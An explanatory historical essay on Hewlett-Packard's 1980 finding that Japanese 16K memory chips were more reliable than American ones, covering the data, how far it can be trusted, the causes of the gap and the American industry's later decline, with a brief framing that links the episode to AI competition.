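# Hewlett-Packard's 1980 finding on Japanese memory chips, and what it suggests about discovering that an AI rival is ahead

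## How Hewlett-Packard came to compare Japanese and American memory chips

On 25 March 1980 Richard W. Anderson, a vice president of the American computer and instrument maker Hewlett-Packard (HP), told a seminar in Washington that the memory chips his company bought from Japan failed far less often than those it bought from American suppliers. American firms had invented these chips and had led the world in semiconductors for three decades, as Langlois and Steinmueller (1999) point out in *Strategy and Circumstance*. Japanese producers went on to take most of the memory market. In *Chip War* (2022), the historian Chris Miller presents the talk as the moment Silicon Valley learned that Japan had overtaken it. The episode is also a possible precedent for how a firm or country that believes it leads in artificial intelligence would find out that a rival had passed it.

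### Memory chips and how buyers tested them

A DRAM (dynamic random access memory) chip holds the programs and data a computer is working on. It stores each bit, a one or a zero, as a small electric charge in a separate cell. The charge leaks away in a fraction of a second, so the computer has to keep rewriting every cell, which is why the memory is called "dynamic". "Random access" means the computer can reach any cell directly, without going through the others first.

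Intel began selling the first commercial DRAM, a 1,024-bit chip, in 1970. Mostek, a Texas company, released a 4,096-bit chip in 1973 and a 16,384-bit chip, known as the 16K, in 1976. The 16K took more than three-quarters of the world DRAM market, according to a figure that Chuck House reproduces in *Thoughts about the Art Fong narrative memoir* (2012). House, who had led a group in HP's corporate engineering, also counts Intel and Texas Instruments among the leading sellers of the period.

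Computer makers bought DRAMs by the thousand. One megabyte of memory took 512 of the 16K chips. Several firms made chips to much the same design, so a buyer could divide its orders among them. Price cutting was the norm for such standard parts, according to *Manufacturing*, a chapter of a study of competition in electronics by the Office of Technology Assessment (1983), a research arm of the US Congress.

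The same chapter describes how the industry tested its chips. A manufacturer makes hundreds of chips at once on a thin slice of silicon, called a wafer, and tests each one there. The share that works is called the yield. The manufacturer packages the working chips and tests them again, but normally runs the full set of tests on only a sample. The buyer and seller agree on how many chips may be defective. At an "acceptable quality level" of 1 percent, a delivery passes if, on average, no more than one chip in a hundred is defective.

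Many buyers then ran their own tests. Incoming inspection, the check on arrival, measures the percentage of delivered chips that do not work. In burn-in, the buyer or the maker runs new chips hot while test equipment exercises them, so that weak ones fail before anyone installs them. This helps because chips fail most often when they are new, and then fail at a very low, steady rate for hundreds of thousands of hours. The field failure rate is the percentage of chips installed in customers' machines that fail per thousand hours of use. Engineers therefore distinguish quality, whether a chip meets its specification when new, from reliability, whether it keeps working.

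Even a low failure rate matters in a machine with many chips. If 0.1 percent of chips fail per thousand hours, a machine with 512 of them will lose one about every 2,000 hours, or twelve weeks of continuous use. At a tenth of that rate, it will run for more than two years between chip failures. A trade estimate from early 1980 put the direct cost of finding and replacing a bad chip at $5 on the circuit board, $50 in the assembled system and $500 at the customer's site. Computer makers therefore had good reason to track which suppliers' chips failed and at what stage.

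### From a shortage to a comparison

According to House, HP had been the top buyer of memory chips from the American makers for a decade. Those makers included Mostek, Intel, Texas Instruments and Motorola. In an earlier blog post, *connecting is such fun* (2009), House calls HP the largest purchaser of memory chips in the world. That can be true only of the open market, because IBM and the telephone equipment maker Western Electric made many of their own chips.

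The journalist T. R. Reid gives the fullest account of events, in an article on the quality expert W. Edwards Deming that House quotes at length. In 1977 HP began to produce a computer that used 16K chips. Its American suppliers could not make enough acceptable ones, so HP, "somewhat reluctantly", also began buying from Japanese manufacturers. The date is plausible. Agilent's *1978*, an index to that year's issues of HP's technical journal, lists "Designing with 16K RAMs" in the January issue, among articles on a new graphics terminal, so HP's engineers must have been working with the chips before then.

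In Reid's version, HP wanted more chips, and nothing suggests that it set out to compare the two countries. But the Japanese chips went through the same factory inspection as the American ones and into comparable machines. HP "gradually began to realize" that the Japanese chips passed inspection more often and that computers containing them ran much longer without a memory failure. Reid adds that the price was about the same.

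HP already had a way of scoring its suppliers. The figures Anderson released include a composite index of ten equally weighted factors, among them inspection results, field failures, cost and delivery schedule. The index looks like a purchasing department's ordinary tool for choosing between vendors, and once it covered firms from both countries, HP could compare the countries with little extra work. The published version lists three Japanese and three American suppliers by number instead of name. The Office of Technology Assessment took the Japanese firms to be Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC, and the American firms to be Intel, Mostek and Texas Instruments.

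House credits HP's corporate quality assurance and says that no other American computer maker did this work with nearly the same rigour. He says most of them built equipment for rooms with controlled temperature and humidity, whereas HP designed its computers for harsher surroundings. House is praising his old employer and offers no survey of the other companies, but his explanation is at least consistent with the first widely noticed figures coming from HP.

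### The seminar of 25 March 1980

Anderson was the vice president in charge of HP's 1000 and 2000 computer lines, according to House. He therefore spoke for the business whose computers stopped working when a memory chip failed. His paper was titled "The Japanese Success Formula: Quality Equals the Competitive Edge".

Reid describes the event only as a meeting of electronics executives, and House calls it a forum. The Office of Technology Assessment, citing the verbatim record, says the Electronic Industries Association of Japan organised it. The seminar was titled "Quality Control: Japan's Key to High Productivity".

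The host matters because the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade group, was then asking the federal government for help against Japanese competition, which it blamed on predatory pricing and state aid. The Japanese industry was offering a different explanation, supported by a large American customer. Anderson would presumably not have been on the programme if HP's records had favoured the American chips. That is a reason for caution about how typical his results were, but it doesn't change what HP's inspectors had counted.

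The American suppliers had grudges against HP that affected how they took the talk. HP and Texas Instruments had fought a price war over pocket calculators, and House says that Texas Instruments infringed HP's patents and threatened to withhold memory chips if HP sued. Intel and HP were competing to build more capable microprocessors. House writes that both suppliers attributed the talk to "sour grapes". Ken Newton, HP's director of procurement when the Los Angeles Times quoted him in *In the Chips* (1995), remembered "screams of outrage and anguish" and a feeling of betrayal. Within a week of the talk, an industry newsletter, the *Rosen Electronics Letter*, had run an item headed "The Quality Goes On Before the (Japanese) Name Goes On".

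### Why the chip makers had not seen the gap

People in the industry had argued for several years about whether Japanese chips were better, with very little data. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a valid comparison would need chips of the same type, tested identically at about the same time and bought to the same specification, ideally for the same customer. A manufacturer's records covered only its own chips, so they could not provide this comparison. A customer that bought one kind of chip from both countries and tested every supplier's deliveries the same way incidentally came close to meeting all these conditions.

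There were few such customers. IBM and Western Electric published nothing on the quality of the chips they made for themselves, and such in-house producers made about 40 percent of the integrated circuits produced in the United States. A toy maker might not test incoming chips, and instead wait for complaints. The American suppliers' own standard also hid the problem. They commonly held that a part need only meet the customer's requirements, and by that measure a firm had nothing to fix if its deliveries stayed within the agreed level of defects. Japanese makers worked to their own in-house standards.

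The reputation of Japanese chip makers also played a part. The Los Angeles Times sums up the American chip makers' view in the 1970s as "Japan was a copier, not an innovator." By 1980, some people in the trade no longer thought so. Two days after Anderson spoke, the trade magazine Electronics (1980) published a cover report on Japanese computers that put Japan's semiconductor industry "at or very near the technology's leading edge". Its 13 March issue had carried an article by T. Goto and N. Manabe, "How Japanese Manufacturers Achieve High IC Reliability". American engineers who read the trade press knew what the Japanese said about their chips, but figures from an American buyer were much harder to find.

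Opinion outside the chip industry was similar. At an American Management Association seminar in April 1980, about 80 percent of attendees thought Japanese products were better than their own firms', although they had come to learn Japanese methods. In August the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, held a discussion whose transcript it published as *Proceedings of a Roundtable Discussion on Product Quality* (1981). Its head, Elmer Staats, said there that buyers sought out Japanese goods, "rightly or wrongly", because they thought they were of higher quality. Texas Instruments' vice president for quality also attended.

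Intel's trouble lay more in how its managers interpreted warnings than in a lack of them. Lécuyer (2019), in *Confronting the Japanese Challenge*, reports that Robert Noyce, one of the founders, returned from visiting customers in Japan in 1978 with news that Japanese firms were delivering chips with many fewer defects. His co-founder Gordon Moore later recalled Noyce's concern. So the news that House says enraged Intel's people in March 1980 was something their own leaders had heard two years earlier.

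Intel's executives nevertheless still explained Japan's success mainly by subsidies, easy capital and a closed home market, and they were slower than most of their American peers to accept that the Japanese were better at manufacturing. Charles Sporck and Floyd Kvamme of National Semiconductor, a neighbouring firm, had recognised a major competitive threat by 1977. Moore learned only in the summer of 1980 that Intel's yields were also well behind, and figures from IBM later confirmed it. In the following years the manager of Intel's Tokyo office pressed the point about Japanese yields, but the manufacturing side did not accept his reports. "Nobody believed him, including me," said Eugene Flath, who ran component production. In 1980 a shortage like the one that had first sent HP to Japan left Intel unable to fill its own DRAM orders, and it directed customers to Japanese suppliers.

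### How later writers tell the story

Accounts disagree on when and where HP disclosed its finding. According to the Los Angeles Times, HP published a study in 1979. Bits&Chips' *Technology ownership is no birthright* repeats the writer Michael Malone's account that an unnamed HP executive confronted the company's suppliers at a conference in Boston, also in 1979. House gives the date as March 1980 in the blog post but February 1980 in the later essay, which also quotes Reid, who gives March.

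The Office of Technology Assessment is the best source here. It wrote only three years later, cites the page of the record where Anderson's figures appear, and states that he first released them at the March seminar. The figures describe HP's suppliers at the end of 1979, which may be why some accounts give the earlier year. Malone's Boston meeting could have been a separate, private warning to suppliers, or a garbled memory of the Washington seminar.

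The accounts also interpret the event differently. Miller places it in chapter 15, "That Competition is Tough", which opens the part of his book called "Leadership Lost?". According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Chip War*, the chapter contrasts American firms' confidence in their lead with the rise of Toshiba, NEC and Sony, and presents Anderson as a gatekeeper of chip purchasing whose findings signal the shift. The next chapter is "At War With Japan". House writes as an insider, interested in the quarrels between the companies and in his own theory that test equipment from HP's Japanese joint venture helped Hitachi and others improve their chips. American chip makers had declined to buy that equipment.

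According to Reid, HP had been using 16K chips for about three years by the time Anderson spoke, and had gradually worked out the difference between the Japanese and American ones from its own inspection results and memory failures. The news was sudden only to the audience, and Reid reports that people in the industry came to call the talk "The Anderson Bombshell".

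## What the figures showed and how far they can be trusted

The table Anderson released in March 1980 compares six suppliers of 16K DRAMs as of the end of 1979. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) reprinted it in an appendix to *Manufacturing*.

| Supplier | Failed incoming inspection (%) | Field failures (% per 1,000 hours) | HP composite index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese 1 | 0 | 0.010 | 89.9 |
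| Japanese 2 | 0 | 0.019 | 87.2 |
| Japanese 3 | 0 | 0.012 | 87.2 |
| American 1 | 0.19 | 0.090 | 86.1 |
| American 2 | 0.11 | 0.059 | 63.3 |
| American 3 | 0.19 | 0.267 | 48.1 |

HP's inspectors rejected about one in 600 American chips on arrival and none of the Japanese ones. Once in use, every American supplier's chips failed more often than any Japanese supplier's. By ordinary standards, all six firms made dependable parts. Even at the average American failure rate, a chip had almost a 99 percent chance of working for a year.

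### What the rates meant for one computer

Take a machine with one megabyte of memory, which needs 512 of these chips, and run it without a break for a year. A year is 8,760 hours, so the chips together run for 512 × 8.76, or about 4,485 thousand hours. The three American field failure rates average 0.139 percent per thousand hours and the three Japanese rates average 0.0137 percent. The expected number of failures in the year is therefore:

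- with American chips, 4,485 × 0.00139 = 6.2
- with Japanese chips, 4,485 × 0.000137 = 0.6

A chip would fail about every two months in the first machine and about every twenty months in the second. If all the chips came from American supplier 3, one would fail every month.

At the trade estimate of $500 for a repair at the customer's site, the American chips would cost about $3,100 a year to replace and the Japanese chips about $300. Defects that HP caught early would cost much less. A set of 512 American chips would contain, on average, 0.8 that failed inspection, which would cost $4 to find on the circuit board, at $5 each, or about $40 in the assembled system, at $50 each. Field failures were therefore the largest expense, even before counting the delayed shipments and upset customers that the same estimate lists as intangible costs.

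The American and Japanese suppliers were closer on HP's composite index, because inspection results and field failures were only two of its ten factors. American supplier 1 scored 86.1, about a point below two of the Japanese firms. American supplier 2 scored only 63.3, even though its chips did better than supplier 1's both at inspection and in the field. Supplier 1 must have made up the difference on other factors, such as cost or delivery. A purchasing manager who went by the index alone would have had little reason to drop supplier 1.

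### Three times worse, or twenty-seven

Depending on which suppliers a writer picks from the table, American chips failed anywhere from three to 27 times as often as Japanese ones.

| Field failure rates compared | Calculation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Worst American, best Japanese | 0.267 ÷ 0.010 | 27 |
| Worst American, worst Japanese | 0.267 ÷ 0.019 | 14 |
| American average, Japanese average | 0.139 ÷ 0.0137 | 10 |
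| Best American, best Japanese | 0.059 ÷ 0.010 | 6 |
| Best American, worst Japanese | 0.059 ÷ 0.019 | 3 |

The ten-to-one ratio of average failure rates is the best single summary, but it depends heavily on American supplier 3, whose rate makes up nearly two-thirds of the sum of the American rates. Without that firm, the ratio drops to between five and six. The averages also count each supplier equally, regardless of how many chips HP bought from it. If HP bought little from supplier 3, the typical American chip it received was better than the average suggests. Comparing the best American supplier with the worst Japanese one requires no averaging, and the gap is still large, at threefold.

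Later writers have mostly quoted one ratio without saying which suppliers it compares. The Los Angeles Times wrote in 1995 that Japanese products had "defect rates one 27th those of U.S.-made products". That matches the most extreme pair in the table, but the newspaper presented it as a comparison of the two countries. *That Competition Is Tough*, an unsigned online retelling from Fab visualizations, states that the best American chips were six times worse than the worst Japanese ones. The correct ratio for that pair is three, and six is the ratio between the best supplier on each side.

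House gives the Japanese advantage as over 1,000 percent at inspection on arrival and 500 percent in use. This table gives no ratio for failures at inspection, because the Japanese rate was zero. Japanese chips also could not have been ten times as likely to pass, since more than 99.8 percent of the American ones passed. House may have mistakenly used the tenfold average for field failures as the inspection figure.

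Miller's *Chip War* appears to use rounded field failure rates, with no Japanese firm above 0.02 percent, the best American firm at 0.09 percent and the worst at 0.26 percent. If so, it omits American supplier 2, at 0.059 percent, which makes the best American rate four and a half times the worst Japanese rate instead of about three times. The worst American rate, 0.267 percent, would also round to 0.27, not 0.26. Neither error would change the finding that the Japanese chips failed less often.

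Anderson's recollection was more moderate than most retellings. In an interview with Electronics (1980) that November, he said HP had appeared to be finding failure rates from American makers "five to six times as great as from the Japanese".

### How quickly the gap narrowed

The November article also reported new HP results. From January to August 1980, HP had put 16K chips from five Japanese and four American suppliers through simulated life tests and then checked how many still met specifications. The Japanese failure rates ranged from 0.05 to 0.35 percent and averaged 0.17 percent. The American rates ranged from 0.50 to 1.20 percent and averaged 0.75 percent.

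Anderson told Electronics that the best American performance was still worse than the worst Japanese, and the November figures bear this out. He also said that American performance was about twice as good as in his earlier report and put the remaining Japanese advantage at "about a 3:1 superiority". The averages give 4.3 to 1, so his estimate, if anything, understated the Japanese lead. The November figures measure failures after burn-in, whereas the March table counts rejects on arrival and failures in use, so the difference between ten to one in March and four to one in November can't be read as a narrowing of the gap.

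HP's third set of figures, which Anderson presented in Washington in April 1981, does allow a comparison over time. It gives failure rates after burn-in for four Japanese and three American suppliers in each half of 1980:

| Supplier | First half of 1980 (%) | Second half of 1980 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese 1 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Japanese 2 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Japanese 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Japanese 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
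| Japanese average | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| American 1 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| American 2 | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| American 3 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| American average | 0.97 | 0.35 |

In six months the American average went from about four times the Japanese one to less than one and a half times. Two of the three American suppliers were now ahead of two of the four Japanese suppliers, so Anderson's remark about the best American and the worst Japanese no longer held. *Manufacturing* credits the improvement partly to the competitive pressure that followed the publicity. The figures can't show whether the American firms made better chips or screened out more of the bad ones before shipping, since either would reduce the failures customers see.

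Charles Sporck of National Semiconductor, an American manufacturer, told a conference in October 1980 that customers' tests had rejected as many as 0.85 percent of his company's parts in fiscal 1979 but only 0.1 percent by the end of fiscal 1980. He was aiming for 0.05 percent the following year. Electronics reported this as a vigorous rebuttal of Anderson, and Sporck believed the figures were representative of the American industry. They come from a manufacturer describing its own products, and from different tests, so they can't show whether National had caught up with the Japanese. But they support Anderson on one point, that there was plenty of room for improvement at the start, since National cut its reject rate by a factor of eight in about a year.

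By early 1982 some people in the industry thought the gap had closed. John Nangle, a research engineer in Dallas, wrote to the New York Review of Books that a consulting firm, Integrated Circuit Engineering, had compared American and Japanese memory chips and found no significant difference in quality. He was answering an article by Robert Reich, who replied that Japanese chips were still cheaper, better and more advanced. Reich supported this with sales figures, which are poor evidence about failure rates because buyers also choose on price and availability. A year later, OTA cited reports that 16K chips from several American firms were now about as good as Japanese ones on average, but thought that Japanese firms overall might still be ahead.

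### What other buyers found

HP was only one customer, so its experience should be compared with that of others. OTA hired a contractor, Consultant Services Institute, which sent about 200 questionnaires to makers and buyers of integrated circuits and visited plants in both countries. *Manufacturing* prints the results for several types of memory chip.

At incoming inspection, buyers rejected an average of 0.87 percent of Japanese 16K chips and 1.7 percent of American ones. OTA called this a large margin, but the two groups overlapped: the worst of the three Japanese suppliers, at 1.77 percent, did worse than three of the four American ones. The fourth American supplier, at 4.11 percent, raised the American average, which would also be 0.87 percent without it. That comparison is a little unfair because it still includes the worst Japanese supplier. If the worst firm is removed from both sides,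 the Japanese rejection rate is again about half the American one.

The survey's reject rates at inspection are also much higher than HP's. Other buyers rejected Japanese chips about five times as often as HP rejected American ones. HP may have received better chips, or its inspectors may have run different tests. Either way, reject rates are useful mainly for comparing suppliers to the same buyer.

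The two countries differed more clearly in field failures. Japanese 16K chips failed at an average rate of 0.027 percent per thousand hours and American ones at 0.125 percent, between four and five times as high. But the best of the six American suppliers, at 0.0167 percent, beat two of the three Japanese ones, whereas no American firm in HP's table did that well.

For older chips, the Japanese advantage was less consistent. Buyers rejected 1.07 percent of Japanese 4K chips on arrival and 0.53 percent of American ones, though the Japanese figure came from a single supplier. In the field, the survey recorded no failures for Japanese 4K chips, again from one supplier, and failure rates of 0.05 to 0.10 percent per thousand hours for chips from three American firms. For the still older 1K chip, with one supplier from each country, the American version was slightly more reliable.

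Lots from the same firm varied widely in quality. One American supplier of 16K chips sent some lots with no rejects and others with 12.4 percent rejects. The worst Japanese lots reached 5 percent. Even the most consistent 16K supplier, a Japanese firm, had a fivefold difference between its best and worst lots. A buyer who judged either country by a few lots could easily have reached the wrong conclusion.

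Other evidence in *Manufacturing* supports HP more directly. An independent testing firm found that about 4 percent of American integrated circuits failed screening and burn-in, against 1 to 2 percent of Japanese ones. An executive at Data General, an American maker of minicomputers, said good Japanese lots had a reject rate of about 0.03 percent and good American lots about 0.3 percent. Japanese memory chips were the only chips his company had stopped burning in. That decision is better evidence than an opinion in a questionnaire, because a computer maker that skips a test risks higher repair costs of its own. Together, these sources support a Japanese lead in 16K chips at the end of the 1970s, though most put it at two to five times instead of ten.

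### Objections to HP's data

American chip makers complained mainly that Japanese firms sorted their chips and sent the best ones to important customers such as HP. Critics called this "quality dumping" and said it was an expensive way to buy market share. They predicted that once American competitors had gone, the Japanese firms would raise prices and ship their normal, poorer chips. The Los Angeles Times recalled American executives saying that Japan was cheating by screening out defective chips.

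OTA accepted that manufacturers in many countries sometimes sort their products this way, and that American chip firms did it for demanding customers. It doubted that Japanese firms were doing it generally. Sending the best chips to the United States would leave worse ones for other customers, including those in Japan, and the firms would risk losing those customers. HP did get much better Japanese chips than other buyers in the survey reported, as one would expect if the accusation were true. But it also got much better American chips than they did, by a factor of about ten at inspection. Special treatment from Japanese firms alone would not explain both differences.

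Sorting also matters less to a buyer than to a rival manufacturer. HP's customers had fewer breakdowns whether the Japanese made fewer bad chips or were more careful to throw them away. The distinction is important for judging which country was better at manufacturing, but HP's figures can't show which happened, because they cover only the chips that arrived at HP's factory and how long they lasted.

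A second objection concerned HP's motives. House says that HP's quarrels with Texas Instruments and Intel made Anderson's criticism look like "a vendetta" rather than a disinterested report. HP also stood to gain if the talk frightened its suppliers into doing better. But a company trying to embarrass American suppliers would probably not have published an index that put one of them within about a point of two Japanese firms. House himself concludes that "the difficulty was the data".

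In *Together Forever*, a memoir written about forty years later, Anderson describes the trouble HP had with one supplier's chips, which kept failing intermittently. HP's engineers opened several and found loose bits of contact wire inside, which could cause a short circuit when someone moved the computer. They couldn't open every chip, so they put each computer on a shake table to provoke the fault before shipping it. Anderson doesn't name the supplier or say whether these were memory chips, so the story can't confirm the figures in the table. It does suggest that HP's complaints about quality began in its factory and had little to do with its quarrels.

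The lack of sample sizes is a more serious weakness. Suppose HP inspected 1,000 chips from a Japanese supplier and found none bad. By a standard statistical rule, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, worse than any American rate in the table. With 10,000 chips, the upper limit drops to about 0.03 percent, well below every American rate. The zeros are therefore impressive only if HP tested many thousands of chips from each firm.

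The same problem affects the field data. A rate of 0.010 percent per thousand hours is one failure in ten million hours of use. To record ten failures, HP would have needed about 11,400 chips running for a year, enough for 22 machines with a megabyte each. As the largest buyer on the open market, HP presumably had far more than that in service. If so, chance is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference between the countries, but it could easily have changed the order of the three Japanese firms. The 27-to-1 ratio is the most vulnerable to chance, because it compares the highest rate in the table with the lowest.

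HP had turned to Japan because American suppliers could not make enough acceptable chips, so the table may reflect a temporary bad period for those suppliers. Their fast recovery in 1980 fits that explanation, but it would fit equally well if they had not been trying hard enough before.

OTA considered HP's interest in pressing its suppliers and still took the figures seriously. According to *Manufacturing*, the semiconductor industry generally accepted HP's test results as valid but argued about the reasons for them. That acceptance is good evidence for the results, because the American firms had their own test records and a strong incentive to publish any that contradicted HP. American chip makers and buyers also agreed that Japanese firms had delivered better quality in the mid to late 1970s.

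The finding they accepted was about memory chips. Nangle pointed out that the Japanese led in the manufacturing quality of one type of chip, the DRAM, but not in that of microprocessors or telecommunications chips. He thought the Japanese were far behind in microprocessor design. The finding also did not cover the chips that IBM and Western Electric made for themselves. HP could not buy IBM's memory chips, which may have been the best American ones in 1980.

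## How the quality gap arose and what became of the Japanese lead

### How Japanese firms made better chips

Japanese electronics firms made production workers responsible for quality. According to OTA's *Manufacturing*, workers accepted or rejected the parts that reached their stations, line managers were responsible for the results, and separate quality control departments were small. American firms relied more on specialist inspectors, whom production managers often saw as an obstacle. Manufacturing also had little prestige in American industry, where engineers in administrative jobs earned 50 percent more than those in production. Japanese companies, by contrast, often rotated young design engineers through their factories.

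Training differed too. Matsushita, a Japanese electronics company, trained new assembly workers for a month, including a week on quality control, before they joined the line. A new American worker typically got a few minutes with a foreman.

Many of the Japanese firms' quality methods were American. After the war, Japanese managers knew that foreigners thought their exports shoddy, and the Union of Japanese Scientists and Engineers looked abroad for expertise. W. Edwards Deming and Joseph Juran, American authorities on statistical quality control, lectured widely in Japan in the 1950s. They taught firms to measure their output to detect when a process was going wrong. A 1956 radio course on quality for foremen sold about 100,000 textbooks. OTA found little evidence that Japanese firms had taken the statistics further than anyone else. Their achievement was to get ordinary employees to care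 about defects and look for them.

Japanese chipmakers relied heavily on testing and burn-in during production, which removed weak chips before they reached customers. They also seem to have made fewer bad chips in the first place. In a 1994 interview that Lécuyer quotes, Gordon Moore of Intel recalled that his engineers used to remove a source of contamination only after proving that it lowered yields. The Japanese simply cleaned everything, including the chemicals and the gas lines. In 1986 about 75 percent of the chips on a Japanese wafer worked, against 60 percent on an American one, so a Japanese firm got a quarter more good chips per wafer. Stricter screening could not have produced that advantage, since rejecting more chips lowers the yield.

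Suppliers and buyers also worked closely together. A Japanese buyer tested every chip from a new supplier, then only samples, and might stop testing if fewer than one in 10,000 was defective. The buyer expected the supplier to guarantee the rest. One American customer was surprised when its Japanese supplier sent a team of engineers to investigate a batch with 0.25 percent defects, a rate not much worse than HP's American suppliers normally delivered. The big Japanese chip makers were also the country's main chip users, so they wanted reliable parts for themselves.

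Chuck House also credits test equipment from HP's Japanese joint venture with Yokogawa. In the early 1970s the venture developed a test set that could check how deeply a manufacturer had diffused chemicals into the silicon, and House argues that it raised Japanese yields and made the chips more consistent. The venture did make 40 percent of its sales in Japan in 1979, against about 5 percent for most HP product lines. But House gives no results from any chip factory before and after it bought the test set. His chronology is also unreliable. He says Japanese firms won a 128K generation in 1983, but the standard DRAM went from 64K to 256K. OTA thought Japanese production equipment was no better than American, and noted that Japanese firms still bought much of it from the United States. The test set may have helped, but this is one participant's view, and the other causes have better evidence.

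### What helped Japanese firms expand

Japanese firms needed factories as well as reliable chips to supply most of the world. In *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996*, Langlois and Steinmueller attribute much of the difference in capacity between Japanese and American firms to finance. American chip companies had thin profits and usually no parent company to draw on, so they cut investment in each downturn and ran short of capacity in each upturn. One such recession delayed American production of the 16K chip, which is consistent with the shortage that led HP to buy from Japan. Japanese chip makers belonged to large electronics companies that could fund chip production with money from their other businesses.

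Capital was also cheaper in Japan. According to *Microwave Journal*'s review of *Chip War*, this kept Japan a centre for new chip factories even after American quality had improved.

The government also supported research. The telephone company NTT ran a programme from 1975 to 1981 that cost about ¥40 billion ($180 million). The trade and industry ministry, MITI, ran the better-known VLSI Project from 1976 to 1980. VLSI stands for "very large-scale integration", the packing of many more transistors onto a chip. The project cost ¥73.7 billion ($330 million), of which the government paid 40 percent. In *The Origins of the U.S.-Japanese Semiconductor Dispute* (1987), the political scientist Jeffrey Hart considered the VLSI programme crucial to bringing Japanese firms to the technological frontier.

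The details make the joint research look less impressive. Langlois and Steinmueller report that the companies strongly opposed a shared laboratory and accepted it only to get the subsidies. They spent 80 to 85 percent of the budget in their own laboratories. Much of the work went into drawing circuits with electron beams or X-rays, which had still not replaced light by the late 1990s. MITI also had to raise its target from a 256K to a 1-megabit chip when Matsushita, which was not in the project, announced that it had already reached the original target. MITI's subsidies totaled about $130 million. Korean companies later spent nearly $1.2 billion in two years to enter the chip market, so the subsidies could have paid for only a small part of Japan's expansion.

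Japanese firms also had a protected home market. From 1965 to 1972, the government largely kept American chip makers from setting up in Japan as they had in Europe. By the time it relaxed the rules in the mid-1970s, Japanese firms were almost ready to challenge the Americans. In the early 1970s, nearly half of the integrated circuits used in Japan went into calculators. Calculators needed chips that drew little power, so Japanese firms learned to make a type of circuit called CMOS. By 1983–84, CMOS had become cheaper than NMOS, the type American firms preferred, and the Americans had to catch up.

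Protection and subsidies can't explain why Japanese chips failed less often in HP computers. Cheap capital might explain a little of the difference, because it made automation and cleaner factories easier to afford.

### Better American chips and a falling American share

Japanese firms already had 43 percent of the American market for 16K chips at the end of 1979, according to Hart, three months before Anderson spoke. Their share of later generations was much higher. Langlois and Steinmueller reproduce these peak market shares from the research firm Dataquest:

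| DRAM generation | Japanese firms (%) | American firms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1K | 5 | 95 |
| 4K | 17 | 83 |
| 16K | 41 | 59 |
| 64K | 71 | 29 |
| 256K | 92 | 8 |
| 1-megabit | 96 | 4 |
| 4-megabit | 98 | 2 |

The figures leave out the chips that IBM and AT&T made for themselves. Each pair adds up to 100, so they also seem to leave out Korean and European firms.

The 64K chip was the turning point. Japanese firms chose a conservative design that they could make by scaling up their existing process, while American firms tried new designs and new processes together, and Intel, Mostek and National Semiconductor all ran into production trouble. By the end of 1981 Japanese firms supplied almost 70 percent of the 64K chips sold on the open American market. In 1984 they brought out 256K chips before several major American firms, and by 1986 they had over 90 percent of that market.

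American quality was improving over the same period, and HP's figures showed most of the gap closing during 1980. Yet the American share halved in the next generation and then fell to 8 percent. If unreliable chips had been the main reason for the American losses, the improvement in quality should at least have slowed them.

Quality could still have been a cause of the Japanese lead. Buyers may have kept distrusting American chips after the chips improved. HP's results also covered a mature product, and a new generation could bring new faults. One buyer of 64K chips, for example, told OTA that even the better of its two American suppliers had 100 times as many soft errors as its Japanese ones. A soft error occurs when a stray particle changes a stored bit without damaging the chip. Langlois and Steinmueller think that American firms in general only began to match Japanese defect levels in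 the early 1990s, which suggests that HP's suppliers were ahead of the rest or that the gap reopened with newer chips.

Intel's experience points to a better explanation, that the defects HP counted came from a wider weakness in manufacturing. Intel hired more test engineers, bought better testers and, from 1981, adopted Japanese quality methods. Some customers came to trust its chips enough to skip incoming inspection. Lécuyer says that defects fell from 8.5 per million in 1980 to 1 per million in 1984. Those figures are implausibly low, because HP had been rejecting more than 1,000 per million from every American supplier. He may have meant per thousand, which would put Intel's starting point at 0.85 percent, the same as National's in 1979.

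But Intel's chips were still expensive to make. Its yields had doubled by mid-1984, but only to 50 percent, and its machines ran just a fifth of the time. Intel engineers who visited Japanese factories from the autumn of 1983 found yields of around 90 percent and much lower costs. A customer like HP could see whether a chip worked, but not how many the manufacturer had thrown away to deliver it. American firms could therefore close most of the gap Anderson had measured and still be unable to match Japanese prices.

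### The price collapse of 1985 and Intel's exit

Chip makers had invested heavily in the early 1980s, and when demand fell in 1985 they had far too much capacity. They also had a reason to keep selling at a loss, because the experience a firm gains from making more chips lowers the cost of later ones. Almost all the major firms lost money that year, and the American chip industry lost $1 billion and 54,000 jobs. NEC overtook Texas Instruments as the world's largest seller of semiconductors.

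Intel's worst losses came from EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents when the power is off. Japanese firms cut EPROM prices by 90 percent in nine months, and the price of Intel's most advanced EPROM fell from $30 to about $3. An Intel employee in Denver found a flyer in which Hitachi urged salesmen, "Don't quit until you win!" Hitachi told them to undercut Intel by 10 percent, and then by another 10 percent if Intel responded.

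By then DRAMs brought in only 5 percent of Intel's sales, and they consistently lost money. In November 1984 Moore and Andrew Grove, who ran the company with him, decided not to put their new 1-megabit DRAM into production. A year later they announced that Intel was leaving the business it had started. Most other American firms left too. Apart from companies like IBM that made chips for their own use, the only ones that remained were Texas Instruments, which made its DRAMs in Japan, and Micron, a smaller company in Idaho.

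Intel's crisis continued after it left DRAMs. Its sales fell from $1.62 billion in 1984 to $1.26 billion in 1986, and it lost $200 million that year.

### Dumping cases, the 1986 agreement and Sematech

American chip makers asked their government for help. In June 1985 the Semiconductor Industry Association filed a complaint about access to the Japanese market. Micron then accused Japanese firms of dumping 64K DRAMs (selling them in the United States below cost). Intel, National Semiconductor and Advanced Micro Devices brought a similar case over EPROMs in the autumn, and in December the Commerce Department opened its own investigation into 256K and 1-megabit DRAMs.

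The accusation was not clear-cut. Langlois and Steinmueller point out that selling below cost early on is sensible when experience lowers costs, and that Texas Instruments had pioneered the practice in the 1960s and 1970s. But the US authorities sided with the American chip makers and began announcing penalties.

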